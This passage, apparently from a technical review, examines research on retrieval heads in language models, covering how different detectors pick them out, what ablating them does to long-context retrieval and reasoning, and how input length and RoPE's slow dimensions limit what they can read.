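Nearly all the heads that passed before the long training still passed after it. In the design with the narrowest heads, however, three of the seven heads that passed at the end were new, which shows that long training can also add heads to the set. To detect the early heads on long inputs before the long training, Tokui and colleagues had to apply a correction that rescales the attention scores. They did not need the correction afterwards.

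In another experiment, they froze the matrices of all the heads during the long training. Average scores on the RULER tasks still rose by 4.0 points with 256 entries per head and 7.4 points with 512, but did not rise with 128. Unfreezing the matrices added only about 2 points in each design. At least with the wider heads, most of the improvement came from other parts of the model, which supply the heads with their input and process their output.

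Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, followed a much larger model, Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, as its context window grew from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Of the 30 highest-scoring heads, 24 were still in the top 30 after the first 20 billion tokens of training. At each later stage, 28 or 29 of the previous stage's top 30 remained. A random selection of 30 heads would include about one of them. Liang and colleagues conclude that long training amplifies existing heads instead of replacing them. However, they compared only neighbouring stages, and small changes can accumulate, so we can be sure only that at least 17 of the original 30 heads were in the top 30 at the end. The starting model could also already handle 32,000 tokens, so the study does not test a model trained only on short texts.

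Growth in retrieval heads does not track everything a model gains from long training. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) reports that the number of heads scoring above 0.1 rose from 10 to 13 or 14. The scores of the original ten levelled off, but at a different point from performance on long inputs.

These results count against a strong form of version (a), in which long-context training builds a new set of heads that only long inputs use. They do not rule out a weaker form, in which a head exists before long-context training but is active only when the input is long, because the comparisons are between models and not between short and long inputs to the same model.

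### Removing the heads

A high score shows that a head attends to the right token, but the model might not need that head. Wu and colleagues therefore masked heads and repeated the needle test with new needles. Llama-2-7B-80K's accuracy was 63.6 percent with its 20 highest-scoring heads masked, compared with 94.7 percent when 20 other heads were masked at random. When they masked about 50 retrieval heads, roughly 5 percent of all heads, the needle-test scores of Llama-2-7B-80K, Yi-6B-200K and Mixtral all fell below 50. Masking random heads reduced scores far less. The ICLR version adds a similar result for Jamba, which combines attention layers with state-space layers.

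*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) repeated the experiment with a simpler detector and found a complete collapse in one model and a partial collapse in another.

Wu and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into three types:

- **Incomplete retrieval.** The model reproduces part of the needle, for instance the visit to Dolores Park without the sandwich. These errors began when the researchers masked heads with scores above 0.4, which in Llama-2-7B-80K means about nine heads.
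- **Hallucination.** The model invents a fluent answer, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. This became more common as they masked more heads.
- **Wrong extraction.** The model copies something irrelevant from the haystack.

Some of these errors also occurred with no heads masked. In wrong extractions, the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong passage. In hallucinations, they attended mainly to the first tokens of the input, the attention sink. This link between the heads' behaviour and the type of error supports the paper's claim that retrieval heads explain whether an answer is faithful to the text, but it does not show where the failure began. A head forms its query from information supplied by earlier layers, so the heads' inactivity during hallucinations may be a symptom of a fault in those layers.

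### Question answering and written reasoning

The remaining experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and tasks closer to ordinary use. For one task, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions about paragraphs from recent news articles, so that the model could not know the answers from its training. They scored each answer by its overlap with a reference answer (F1). The intact model scored 55.7. With 50 retrieval heads masked it scored 47.5, and with 100 masked it scored 32.3. Masking the same numbers of random heads gave scores of 56.7 and 55.4. The paper reports "reductions of 9.2% and 23.1%", but these are differences in points from the random-head results. Compared with the intact model, the losses are 8.2 and 23.4 points, or about 15 and 42 percent of its score.

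They also tested reasoning, with and without instructions to write out the steps. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions, and MuSiQue of questions that require combining several facts:

| Task | Intact | 50 retrieval heads masked | 100 retrieval | 50 random | 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, written steps | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
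| MMLU, written steps | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
| MMLU, answer only | 57.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.2 |
| MuSiQue, written steps | 11.4 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 14.2 | 11.3 |
| MuSiQue, answer only | 17.2 | 16.0 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 12.5 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that written reasoning depends on retrieval heads, because each step refers back to the question and to earlier steps, whereas direct answers come mostly from knowledge stored in the MLPs. The results for GSM8K and MMLU with written steps support the claim about written reasoning. One model with its retrieval heads masked had to add up the cost of three pairs each of shorts, pants and shoes, and left out the shoes.

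The evidence for the second half is weaker. Without written steps, the intact model solves only 2.5 percent of the GSM8K problems, so masking could hardly lower its score. MMLU is the only one of the three benchmarks on which direct answers start out accurate and stay accurate. MuSiQue fits the account poorly. Its scores with written steps barely change, and masking random heads lowers its direct-answer scores more than masking retrieval heads does.

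Even masking 100 random heads more than halves the GSM8K score, so part of the damage in the retrieval condition comes simply from losing a tenth of the model's heads. Since only 3 to 6 percent of heads pass the threshold of 0.1, many of the 100 "retrieval heads" masked do not meet the paper's definition.

The GSM8K result also matters for the question of length, although Wu and colleagues do not discuss this. The maths problems are only a few sentences long, yet solving them depends on heads identified on inputs of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Accuracy is 2.0 percent with those heads disabled, compared with 21.3 percent with random heads disabled. This is evidence against a clean division between short-input and long-input heads.

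The ICLR version uses a few examples to extend the claim from copying to paraphrase. With 100 retrieval heads masked, the model turned a sentence about the forest of "Lunthera" into a garbled one about the "Lunthara Woods". With 100 random heads masked instead, it paraphrased well. These selected, unscored examples suggest that the heads do more than copy text, but do not measure how much more.

### What masking can prove

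It is doubtful that the random heads used for comparison are a fair sample of the other heads, since around half or more of the heads in these models have a retrieval score of zero and retrieval heads may cluster in particular layers. *HeadMem* (2026) uses a stricter control, in which each random head comes from the same layer as one of 16 detected heads. On a RULER task at 32,000 tokens, masking the 16 detected heads lowered the score to 54.4, and masking the random sets did less damage once a single critical head was left out of each. But masking either of two heads in layer 8 that the detector had not selected lowered the score by 16.9 and 10.3 points respectively, while masking any of six other heads from the random sets lowered it by at most 0.8. A head can evidently be essential to retrieval without being detected, perhaps because it prepares information for the detected heads. If a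 random control includes such a head, the retrieval heads will look less special than they are.

Some heads interfere with retrieval. *SEAL* (2025) removed one head at a time from LongChat-7B and asked the model to find a number in a list of lines. Accuracy rose or fell by roughly 20 percent, depending on the head. The effects were consistent between medium and long inputs, which again suggests that the same heads matter at both. Because removing a head can help or hurt, the result of masking 50 heads at once combines gains and losses.

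In the preprint, retrieval heads "compensate each other's functionality", which the ICLR version softens to "complement one another". These phrases describe different situations, but the 63.6 percent accuracy that remains without the top 20 heads fits both. If the weaker heads became active only because the stronger ones were missing, like the backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit, the drop in accuracy understates what the strongest heads normally do. The collapse at about 50 heads could then mean that the researchers had removed the backups as well.

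How a head is masked also matters. The code's instructions describe masking the head in the attention matrix or, with a faster attention implementation, masking its query. If the second method sets the query to zero, all the head's scores become equal, so the head still outputs an average over every earlier token instead of being switched off.

These experiments show that the models need a small group of heads to recite a needle reliably. They do not show what information each head contributes, or whether the heads would suffice if the rest of the model were disturbed. Interchange interventions between long inputs with different needles could address the first question, but Wu and colleagues used only attention weights and masking.

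## Other ways of finding the heads, and how far they agree

The original retrieval score measures attention only while the model is writing its answer, and it counts a head only when the head attends to the word the model is copying. Later detectors measure attention at other times, use more realistic tasks, or take a head's output into account. They select partly different heads, and removing those heads often damages retrieval more than removing the original ones.

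### Attention from the question to the passage

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, measured where heads attend while the model reads the question. The input is a series of passages followed by a question, and labels show which passages are relevant. The score of a head $h$ is

$$\text{QRscore}_h = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in D^*} A^h_{i,j}$$

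where $q$ is the set of question tokens, $D^*$ the set of tokens in the relevant passages, and $A^h_{i,j}$ the head's attention weight from $i$ to $j$. If a question has four tokens, and from them a head gives the relevant passage 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 of its attention, it scores 0.2. All attention to the passage counts, not only the largest weight, and the head need not attend to the words of the answer.

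Zhang and colleagues averaged this score over 70 questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval benchmark, and named the top heads QRHeads. Masking the top 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3 percent of its heads, made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 heads by the original score did much less damage, although those heads were selected using the needle test. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking the top 16 QRHeads also did more damage than masking the top 16 heads by the original score, but the difference narrowed at 32.

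The heads can also be used for search. Zhang and colleagues ranked passages by the attention they received from 16 QRHeads, then gave the model only the top-ranked passages in a new prompt. This improved Llama-3.1-8B's answers by over 10 percent compared with giving it the whole input, which was 90,000 to 120,000 tokens long. The gain held on both LongMemEval and CLIPPER, a test of claims about whole books.

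Part of this gain may come from the shorter prompt. Finding the right passages is also not always enough. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B rose from 28.1 to 48.6 percent on LongMemEval, but it did not improve on CLIPPER. Its heads found 94.6 percent of the relevant chapters there, yet it scored 24.4 with the five selected chapters and 25.2 with the whole book.

On BEIR, a collection of search tasks, re-ranking passages with the QRHeads of Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 out of 100 for quality. Using all the model's heads scored 48.5, and having the model write out a ranking scored 46.3. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, written rankings did better than QRHeads (51.9 against 50.1) but required over 200 calls to the model per question.

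Most of the improvement in re-ranking over the original heads comes from the new formula. On a shuffled version of BEIR, the original heads scored 43.4, and heads chosen by the new formula on the old needle test scored 46.8. Using realistic questions instead of the needle test raised the score only to 47.5.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the length of the inputs used to detect heads. On LongMemEval at 128,000 tokens, heads detected at 32,000 tokens retrieved 85.2 percent of the relevant passages, and heads detected at 128,000 retrieved 85.6 percent. The difference was larger on two re-ranking tasks, 63.9 against 67.2. Heads detected at 32,000 tokens therefore remain useful at 128,000, but both lengths are far longer than the prompts in short-prompt circuit studies.

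A head can have a high QRscore while attending even more to a wrong passage. Suppose one head gives 0.3 of its attention to the right passage and 0.5 to a decoy, while another gives 0.1 and 0.01. The QRscore ranks the first head higher, although that head attends more to the decoy. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (Tran, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each head by its attention to the right passage relative to its attention to 49 similar but wrong ones.

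The correction matters most when passages are nearly identical. In finding duplicate questions, the top eight QRHeads of Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.6, worse than all its heads together (78.7), and the top eight contrastive heads scored 82.3. Average scores over 15 search tasks differ only slightly: 50.0 for the original heads, 50.2 for all heads, 51.3 for QRHeads and 52.1 for contrastive heads.

### What a head writes

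All these scores measure only the QK half of a head, which determines where it reads. Logit-Contribution Scoring, or LOCOS, also measures the OV half. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates the difference with a text that connects a character called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and a question whose answer is "Yuki". One head gives 0.30 of its attention to "Eiffel Tower", but its output has almost no effect on the logit of "Yuki". Another gives the same words only 0.08 of its attention but adds 1.3 to that logit. LOCOS ranks the second head above the first, unlike a detector based on attention.

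The numbers are invented, but the situation is plausible. The tower itself doesn't suggest the name Yuki, so a head can write "Yuki" after reading "Eiffel Tower" only if earlier layers have already brought information about the character to that position.

When the model writes the correct token $y$ at step $t$, the contribution of position $j$ through a given head is

$$\phi_{t,j} = A_{t,j} \; u_y^{\top} W_O v_j$$

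Here $v_j$ is the head's value vector at position $j$, $W_O$ is the matrix that writes it to the residual stream, and $u_y$ is the vector the model uses to compute the logit of $y$. Multiplying by $u_y$ keeps only the part of the head's output that raises or lowers the right answer's logit.

LOCOS then compares the needle $k$ with the rest of an input of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{score}_t = \sum_{j \in k} \phi_{t,j} \; - \; \frac{|k|}{N - |k|} \sum_{j \notin k} \phi_{t,j}$$

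The fraction scales the second sum down to a stretch of text as long as the needle. Without this comparison, a head that favours a certain name wherever it attends would look like a retrieval head. The final score is the average over all steps at which the model writes a correct answer token, counting only trials that it answers acceptably.

In a worked example, again with invented numbers, a needle of 12 tokens lies in an input of 3,000. The needle contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki". The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or about 0.23 for every 12 tokens, so the score is 4.7 minus 0.23, or about 4.5. Over nine tenths of this head's support for "Yuki" comes from outside the needle. A high score therefore means that needle tokens contribute far more than other tokens on average, but most of the head's output can still come from those other tokens. On longer inputs, the needle's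 share of the output could be even smaller for the same score.

The formula also treats each head as if it wrote directly to the output, ignoring what later layers do with the information, so heads that prepare information for other heads may score too low. Gema and colleagues checked this in Gemma-3-27B with a learned correction for each layer. Most of the high scores were still in late layers, but the corrected score also picked out two heads in layer 11 that the uncorrected score had missed.

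### Removing the LOCOS heads

Gema and colleagues detected heads in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families, using NoLiMa, the benchmark in which questions and needles share no distinctive words. The inputs were only 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, so the lists are not evidence about which heads work at 100,000 tokens. To ablate a head, they replaced its query with an average query, so that the head still produces output but the content of the question no longer influences which tokens it attends to.

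They measured the effect on 800 other NoLiMa prompts with ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 1. The intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401. Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads lowered its ROUGE-L to 0.000, while ablating the top 50 heads by the original score lowered it to 0.292. With random heads ablated, it stayed between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating 50 LOCOS heads brought ROUGE-L close to zero in five of the six models and to about 0.1 in Qwen3-32B.

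Under the original score, the best head's value falls from 0.97 on the ordinary needle test to 0.03 on NoLiMa. Gema and colleagues attribute this to heads no longer attending to the word the model writes. Some of the fall may simply reflect NoLiMa's short answers, which are two to five tokens long. If the score still divides by the length of the whole needle, no head can come near 1.

An attention-only version of LOCOS isolates the value of the OV half. It keeps the comparison between needle and surroundings but replaces each contribution with the plain attention weight. Ablating the top 50 heads of this version left Qwen3-8B at 0.148. Roughly half of the advantage over the original score therefore comes from the way LOCOS compares positions, and the rest from what the heads write. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version was better than LOCOS at finding important heads. Ablating 20 heads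 chosen this way reduced the model's score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

Ablating the heads that LOCOS selects could be a circular test, because LOCOS picks heads that raise the logit of the right answer. Removing them must lower that logit, whether or not they retrieve anything. As a control, Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as supporting the right answer mainly from outside the needle. Performance stayed close to the intact model's.

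This control is weaker than it looks because, by their own derivation, a head that reads the needle and lowers the right answer's logit also receives a negative score. Removing such a head would not be expected to hurt performance.

Results on tasks that need no retrieval from the input are a stronger reply. After their LOCOS heads were ablated, the models still named the countries of cities, answered popular trivia questions and did simple sums about as well as before. If these heads supported correct answers of every kind, those scores should have fallen too.

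The ablation also hurt performance on other tasks that require retrieval. With 50 LOCOS heads ablated, Qwen3-8B fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue's multi-fact questions and from 0.62 to 0.20 on the two- and three-fact questions of BABILong. Scores on the ordinary needle test also fell in five of the six models, though less than on NoLiMa. The LOCOS list therefore includes heads that matter for literal copying, despite the paper's title.

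Across six models and two benchmarks, ablating the heads LOCOS found did the most damage in only six of the twelve combinations. On MuSiQue, ablating the heads found by the original score did more damage in both Gemma models and in OLMo. On BABILong, however, ablating the original heads slightly raised accuracy in three models, while ablating the LOCOS heads lowered it in all six.

### How much the lists overlap

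Three groups of researchers published counts of the heads that two detectors have in common:

| Source | Detectors compared | Model | Heads per list | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Original, QRHead | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Original, QRHead | Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 32 |
| Tran and colleagues | Original, QRHead | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 1 |
| Tran and colleagues | Original, contrastive | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0 |
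| Tran and colleagues | QRHead, contrastive | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 3 |
| Tran and colleagues | Original, contrastive | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 16 |
| Tran and colleagues | QRHead, contrastive | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 27 |
| Gema and colleagues | LOCOS, activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 10 | 2 |
| Gema and colleagues | LOCOS, activation patching | Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 3 |

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 32 would share one head on average, and two lists of 64 would share four. The detectors' lists overlap far more than chance, but they have different heads at the top.

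For the comparison with activation patching, Gema and colleagues patched each head's activations from a run with the needle into one where the needle was missing or scrambled, and measured how far the right answer recovered. The small overlap is some evidence against LOCOS, because patching tests a head's effect directly. But patching one head at a time can miss heads whose job other heads can take over, and Gema and colleagues suggest treating the heads on their list as collectively important rather than individually essential.

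Random variation in the test questions explains little of the disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their detection on three separate sets of 128 questions, any two of the resulting 64-head lists for Llama-3.1-8B shared 51 or 53 heads. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), a study of heads that read images, compared several possible causes. Two halves of the same data gave lists of 100 heads with 96 to 99 in common. Changing the image collection reduced this to about 84, changing the type of question to 55, and changing which tokens' attention was measured to 49. Bayram found a rank correlation of only 0.54 between simplified and stricter versions of the same copying score in an OLMo model.

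The detectors also find retrieval heads in different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, seven of the top eight contrastive heads are in layers 13 and 14, while the top eight original heads are spread from layer 5 to layer 27. In the Qwen3 models, LOCOS finds its strongest heads in the last quarter of the layers.

*HeadMem* ranks two heads in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B highest. Its detector processes the document first and the question separately, then compares the question's queries with the document's stored keys. This favours heads that match tokens without needing the question and document in one input. At 128,000 tokens, the 2,048 tokens selected by the top 16 heads included the answer for 80.9 percent of questions, compared with 69.3 percent for a standard keyword search.

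### From one task or model to another

In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues directly tested whether heads found on one task matter for another. They built eight fact-extraction tasks from the annual reports that American companies file with the financial regulator, and used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each task and model, they ranked heads by attention from the question, ablated the top ones and measured accuracy on all eight tasks. Within each model, heads found on one task generally mattered for the others too.

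The comparison between models used the effects of removing heads, because head numbers in different models do not correspond. Finding that one task's heads were especially damaging to remove in one model did little to predict whether the same was true in another. After correcting for the number of heads removed, the correlation explained only 2 to 15 percent of the variation. The models agreed better on which tasks were easiest to disrupt, where the correlation explained 18 to 59 percent. Some kinds of fact may be harder to extract, so any disruption of retrieval would affect them first.

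Anand and colleagues also used activation patching to restore the ablated heads' normal outputs. This recovered a substantial part, and sometimes nearly all, of the probability the right answer had lost. Patching random heads, low-ranked heads or other heads from the same layers did not. This is better evidence than ablation alone that the selected heads carry information about the answer.

Models are likely to differ even when they perform equally well. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared models trained from different random starting points and found that the residual stream was more stable across them than individual heads were.

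The heads appear less interchangeable across tasks that differ more than the questions about company reports did. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) trained two models further to extend their context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, separately for each of three tasks. They compared the heads' retrieval scores between tasks by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of scores are proportional and 0 if no head scores in both. In Llama-3-8B, the similarity was 0.84 between one-fact and three-fact question answering, but 0.44 between one-fact question answering and citing the documents that support a statement. Some of this difference may come from the separate training.

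The citation task also shows that one answer can depend on several groups of heads. Some heads attend to the document number that the model is about to write, while others attend to the text that makes the document relevant. The similarity between the two groups' scores was 0.08, although the scoring formulas also differed slightly. The heads that attend to the relevant text were mostly in the middle layers, which suggests an intermediate step before the model writes the number.

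Zhao and colleagues mainly asked why artificial training data often works worse than real data. On the three-fact task, Llama-3-8B had 129 heads with scores above zero after training on real data, and 74 after training on symbolic lookups with no natural language. Most of the 74 were among the 129. Models generally did better on the citation and three-fact tasks when their artificial data had engaged more of the heads used for real data, but this relationship was weak for one-fact questions.

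Using the right heads was not enough for a model to score well. On one-fact questions, a model trained on symbolic data scored 0.48, compared with 0.82 for one trained on real data. Copying the outputs of 71 heads that were active in both models from the better model into the worse one raised the score to 0.73, while copying the same number of random heads raised it only to 0.50. Zhao and colleagues also tried patching heads that were active only in the better model. Patching the shared heads gave Llama-3-8B a higher score than either alternative in 11 of 17 comparisons. However, in six of those 11 the shared heads led by only 0.01, and in two they did not improve on the unpatched model. In another comparison, random heads did much better than the shared ones (0.70 against 0.51). Zhao and colleagues suggest that training also changes the information these heads receive from earlier parts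 of the model.

Which heads a model uses to retrieve a fact may depend more on the kind of fact than on the form in which the model receives it. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), a study of models that process sound and images, found that a string of digits engaged largely the same heads whether it was spoken or shown in an image, while a different kind of target engaged a partly different set.

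### "Sparse" and "specialised"

Ablations are better evidence that retrieval is sparse than short lists of heads are. Removing a few percent of a model's heads can destroy retrieval, while removing the same number at random has little effect. A short list is not evidence in itself, because researchers choose where to cut the ranking. Even when combined, though, the lists cover only a small share of the heads. For Llama-3.1-8B, Tran and colleagues' three lists of eight contain 20 different heads, 2 percent of the total, and Zhang and colleagues' two lists of 32 contain 56, or 5.5 percent. Retrieval can therefore depend on a small fraction of the heads even though no single detector finds all of them.

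Removing the heads on either of two lists can break the same behaviour, even when the lists overlap little. If the lists contained interchangeable heads working in parallel, the heads on one list should compensate for the loss of the other. Severe damage in both cases fits better with a sequence of steps, in which some heads find the passage while the model reads the question and others later turn its content into an answer. The two groups of heads in the citation task fit this picture. But most of the damage might instead come from removing the few heads that the lists share. Ablating only the heads unique to each list would test this, and none of these comparisons included that test.

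The LOCOS heads are specialised in a limited sense, in that they matter much more for using the input than for recalling stored facts or doing simple sums. They are not specialised for one kind of retrieval, since performance on the literal needle test also falls without them. The company-report heads are not specialised for one task either. None of these experiments rules out other functions for the heads.

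Because the detectors disagree, a researcher who used one on short prompts and another on long documents could find mostly different heads even if the model used the same ones for both. A test of version (a), in which the model uses different heads on long inputs, therefore has to keep the detector and the type of question fixed while the length changes.

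## How length and position limit what a head can read

When an input grows from a page to a book, many more tokens compete for the attention of a head that has to find one fact in it, and that fact may lie much farther from the question. Either change can make the head fail even though its matrices stay the same, as in version (c) of the question.

### More competitors for the same attention

Extra tokens dilute a head's attention, as they did in the "Rome" example. The formula for the weights, called the softmax, also gives the gap in scores that would prevent this. Suppose the needle is a single token whose score is higher by $g$ than the scores of $N$ other tokens, which are all equal. Cancelling the common factor leaves $e^g$ for the needle and 1 for each competitor, so the needle's weight is

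$$A = \frac{e^g}{e^g + N}$$

With $g = 10$, $e^g$ is about 22,000, so the needle gets 0.96 of the attention among 1,000 competitors but 0.18 among 100,000. Setting $A = 1/2$ gives $g = \ln N$, so holding half the attention takes a gap of 6.9 with 1,000 competitors, 11.5 with 100,000 and 13.8 with a million. Each tenfold increase in length adds 2.3 to the required gap. A head can therefore offset a large increase in length by widening the gap modestly, but any fixed gap eventually becomes too small as length grows.

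Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, proved a bound that does not require the competing tokens to have equal scores. If at least $m$ tokens score within $\Delta$ of the needle, the needle's weight is at most $1/(1 + m e^{-\Delta})$. In an input of 100,000 tokens, if 1 percent score within 5 of the needle, the needle's weight cannot exceed 0.13, however low the other 99 percent score.

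Bansal and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on finding one faulty line among 5 to 10,000 lines of code and one invalid entry in a bank log of 25 to 500 transactions. Accuracy fell sharply as the inputs grew longer. Written reasoning helped on short inputs but hardly at all on the longest ones. They explain that the model reads the input with the same heads for every token it writes, so a written step that attends only weakly to the faulty line or invalid entry can carry little of its content.

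One remedy is to train only the query matrices, briefly, on the input itself. This raised Qwen3-4B's average scores by 12.6 and 14.1 points on parts of two long-document benchmarks. The gain fits the dilution account, because new queries can widen the gap between the attention scores of relevant and irrelevant tokens, but training on the text could also help in other ways.

### Where real heads differ

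In real prompts, competing tokens have different attention scores, and these scores change with the input. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) added up to 4,000 tokens of background to one-fact questions from BABILong while keeping the fact the same. In all four models, as the background grew, a given background token became less likely to outrank a token of the fact, but the total number that outranked it rose and the fact's share of attention fell. For example, if the chance of outranking the fact halves from 2 to 1 percent while the background grows from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the number of tokens above the fact doubles from 20 to 40.

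A lower attention weight does not always mean a proportional loss of information. Mudarisov and colleagues kept only the highest-weighted tokens at every head and measured how many the model needed to answer almost as well as before. In several models the number rose with the amount of background text, though the increase was weaker and irregular in Qwen. The number often fell substantially when they rescaled the kept weights to sum to 1. Some tokens had therefore seemed necessary only because dropping them shrank the head's output, not because they held useful information. Likewise, a needle with a weight of 0.18 may be enough if the other tokens' combined contribution doesn't interfere with the answer.

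The attention sink at the first token can also draw attention away from the needle. If it scores as high as the needle, the needle cannot get more than half the attention, even on a short input. Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* that queries and keys in Llama, Gemma and OLMo models form tight clusters. This conflicts with the common picture of attention as a search for the nearest match among scattered keys.

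Some models also limit the gap. QK normalisation rescales queries and keys to a standard length, which makes training more stable and prevents extreme scores. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, names Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 as models that use it, and reports that such design choices affect how well a model adapts to long inputs. If every query and key has 128 entries and a length of $\sqrt{128}$, no score can exceed $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3. If all competitors score zero, a needle can then receive half the attention only up to about 82,000 tokens. Real models can exceed this limit because learned scale factors can raise the maximum score and competitors can score below zero.

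### Fast and slow dimensions

Distance affects a head through RoPE, the rotation of queries and keys. RoPE groups their entries into pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position $p$, it rotates the arrow of pair $n$ by the angle $p\,\omega_n$. When a query meets a key $m$ tokens earlier, only the difference between the two rotations matters, and the pair contributes

$$a_n \cos(m\,\omega_n + \varphi_n)$$

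to the score. The content of the query and key determines $a_n$ and $\varphi_n$. The speeds are $\omega_n = B^{-n/h}$ for $n = 0, \dots, h-1$, where $h$ is the number of pairs and $B$ is a constant called the base.

*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives an example with Llama 3's base of 500,000 and 64 pairs. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair makes more than 5,215 full turns, and the slowest makes about a hundredth of one. If both contribute 1 at distance zero, the fastest pair contributes 0.54 at a distance of one token and −0.99 at three tokens, while the slowest still contributes 0.997 at 32,768 tokens.

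Fast pairs are therefore suited to heads that attend at an exact offset, such as previous-token heads. They help little in finding a fact at an unknown distance, because their contribution could be positive or negative. Slow pairs can match content at almost any distance in the window, but they barely distinguish one position from the next. To extend a model's context window, developers often raise the base, which slows all but the fastest pair.

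### Removing the slow dimensions

Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, provided the first causal evidence that long-distance retrieval depends on the slow dimensions. They used the 20-passage task from *Lost in the Middle* and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They selected heads that attended strongly from the question and answer to the earlier text, and masked some of the 128 dimensions in each. Accuracy, in percent, depended on where the answer was:

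| Model | Dimensions masked | 1st passage | 10th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 60.5 | 53.2 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fastest 32 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 47.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Slowest 16 | 13.8 | 17.3 | 52.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | None | 59.3 | 53.5 | 57.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Fastest 32 | 60.8 | 52.8 | 57.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Slowest 16 | 42.2 | 40.1 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 60.4 | 57.1 | 58.6 |
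| Qwen2.5-7B | Fastest 32 | 60.7 | 51.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Slowest 16 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 19.5 |

Masking the fastest 32 dimensions did little harm, but masking the slowest 16 greatly reduced accuracy. In Llama and OLMo, this loss almost disappeared when the answer was in the last passage, next to the question, so near and far retrieval must differ in some way in these two models. The same heads may use faster dimensions at short range, which would resemble version (b), or heads outside the selected group may supply nearby answers, as in version (a). Qwen showed no such difference between near and far answers.

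In June 2026, Bayram added two controls that Chiang and Yogatama had not used: masking random dimensions and masking other heads. The needle was a sentence with a random five-character passphrase, placed in text from old books, and only an exact answer counted. Bayram first switched off whole heads, at lengths of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Removing the 87 detected heads of OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, and removing 58 heads of Qwen2.5-7B lowered it from 1.00 to 0.58. Removing the same number of random heads had no effect in either model.

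Bayram then zeroed dimensions in the 30 highest-scoring heads of OLMo-2, using inputs of 4,096 tokens:

| Dimensions zeroed per head | Accuracy, slowest dimensions | Accuracy, random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

Zeroing the slowest 16 dimensions in other heads from the same layers left accuracy at 1.00, so the damage was specific to the retrieval heads. In OLMo-2, perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 0.9 percent, so the damage was also largely limited to retrieval. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose by about 10 percent, so the slow dimensions in that model also matter for general language modelling.

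OLMo-2 has a rotary base of 500,000, so its 32 slowest dimensions form pairs that turn by less than 13 degrees over 4,096 tokens. They contain almost no information about position at that length. Bayram concludes that these dimensions matter because they encode long-range position, but it is more plausible that the heads use them to match the content of the question with the content of the needle, since distance hardly changes that match.

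The effect was slightly larger on longer inputs. With the slowest 16 dimensions zeroed in the same 30 heads, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.28 at 4,096 tokens and 0.22 at 8,192. The comparison comes from a single run, and scores from three runs at 4,096 tokens ranged from 0.28 to 0.34. It is therefore weak evidence that dependence on slow dimensions grows with length.

Altering too few heads can hide the effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, zeroing slow dimensions lowered accuracy by 0.045 when applied to 30 percent of the detected heads, by 0.585 when applied to half, and by 0.975 when applied to all. In Mistral-7B, accuracy fell by 0.005, 0.225 and 0.69 at 31, 62 and 100 percent. With about half the detected heads altered, accuracy fell significantly in all five models Bayram tested, from four families.

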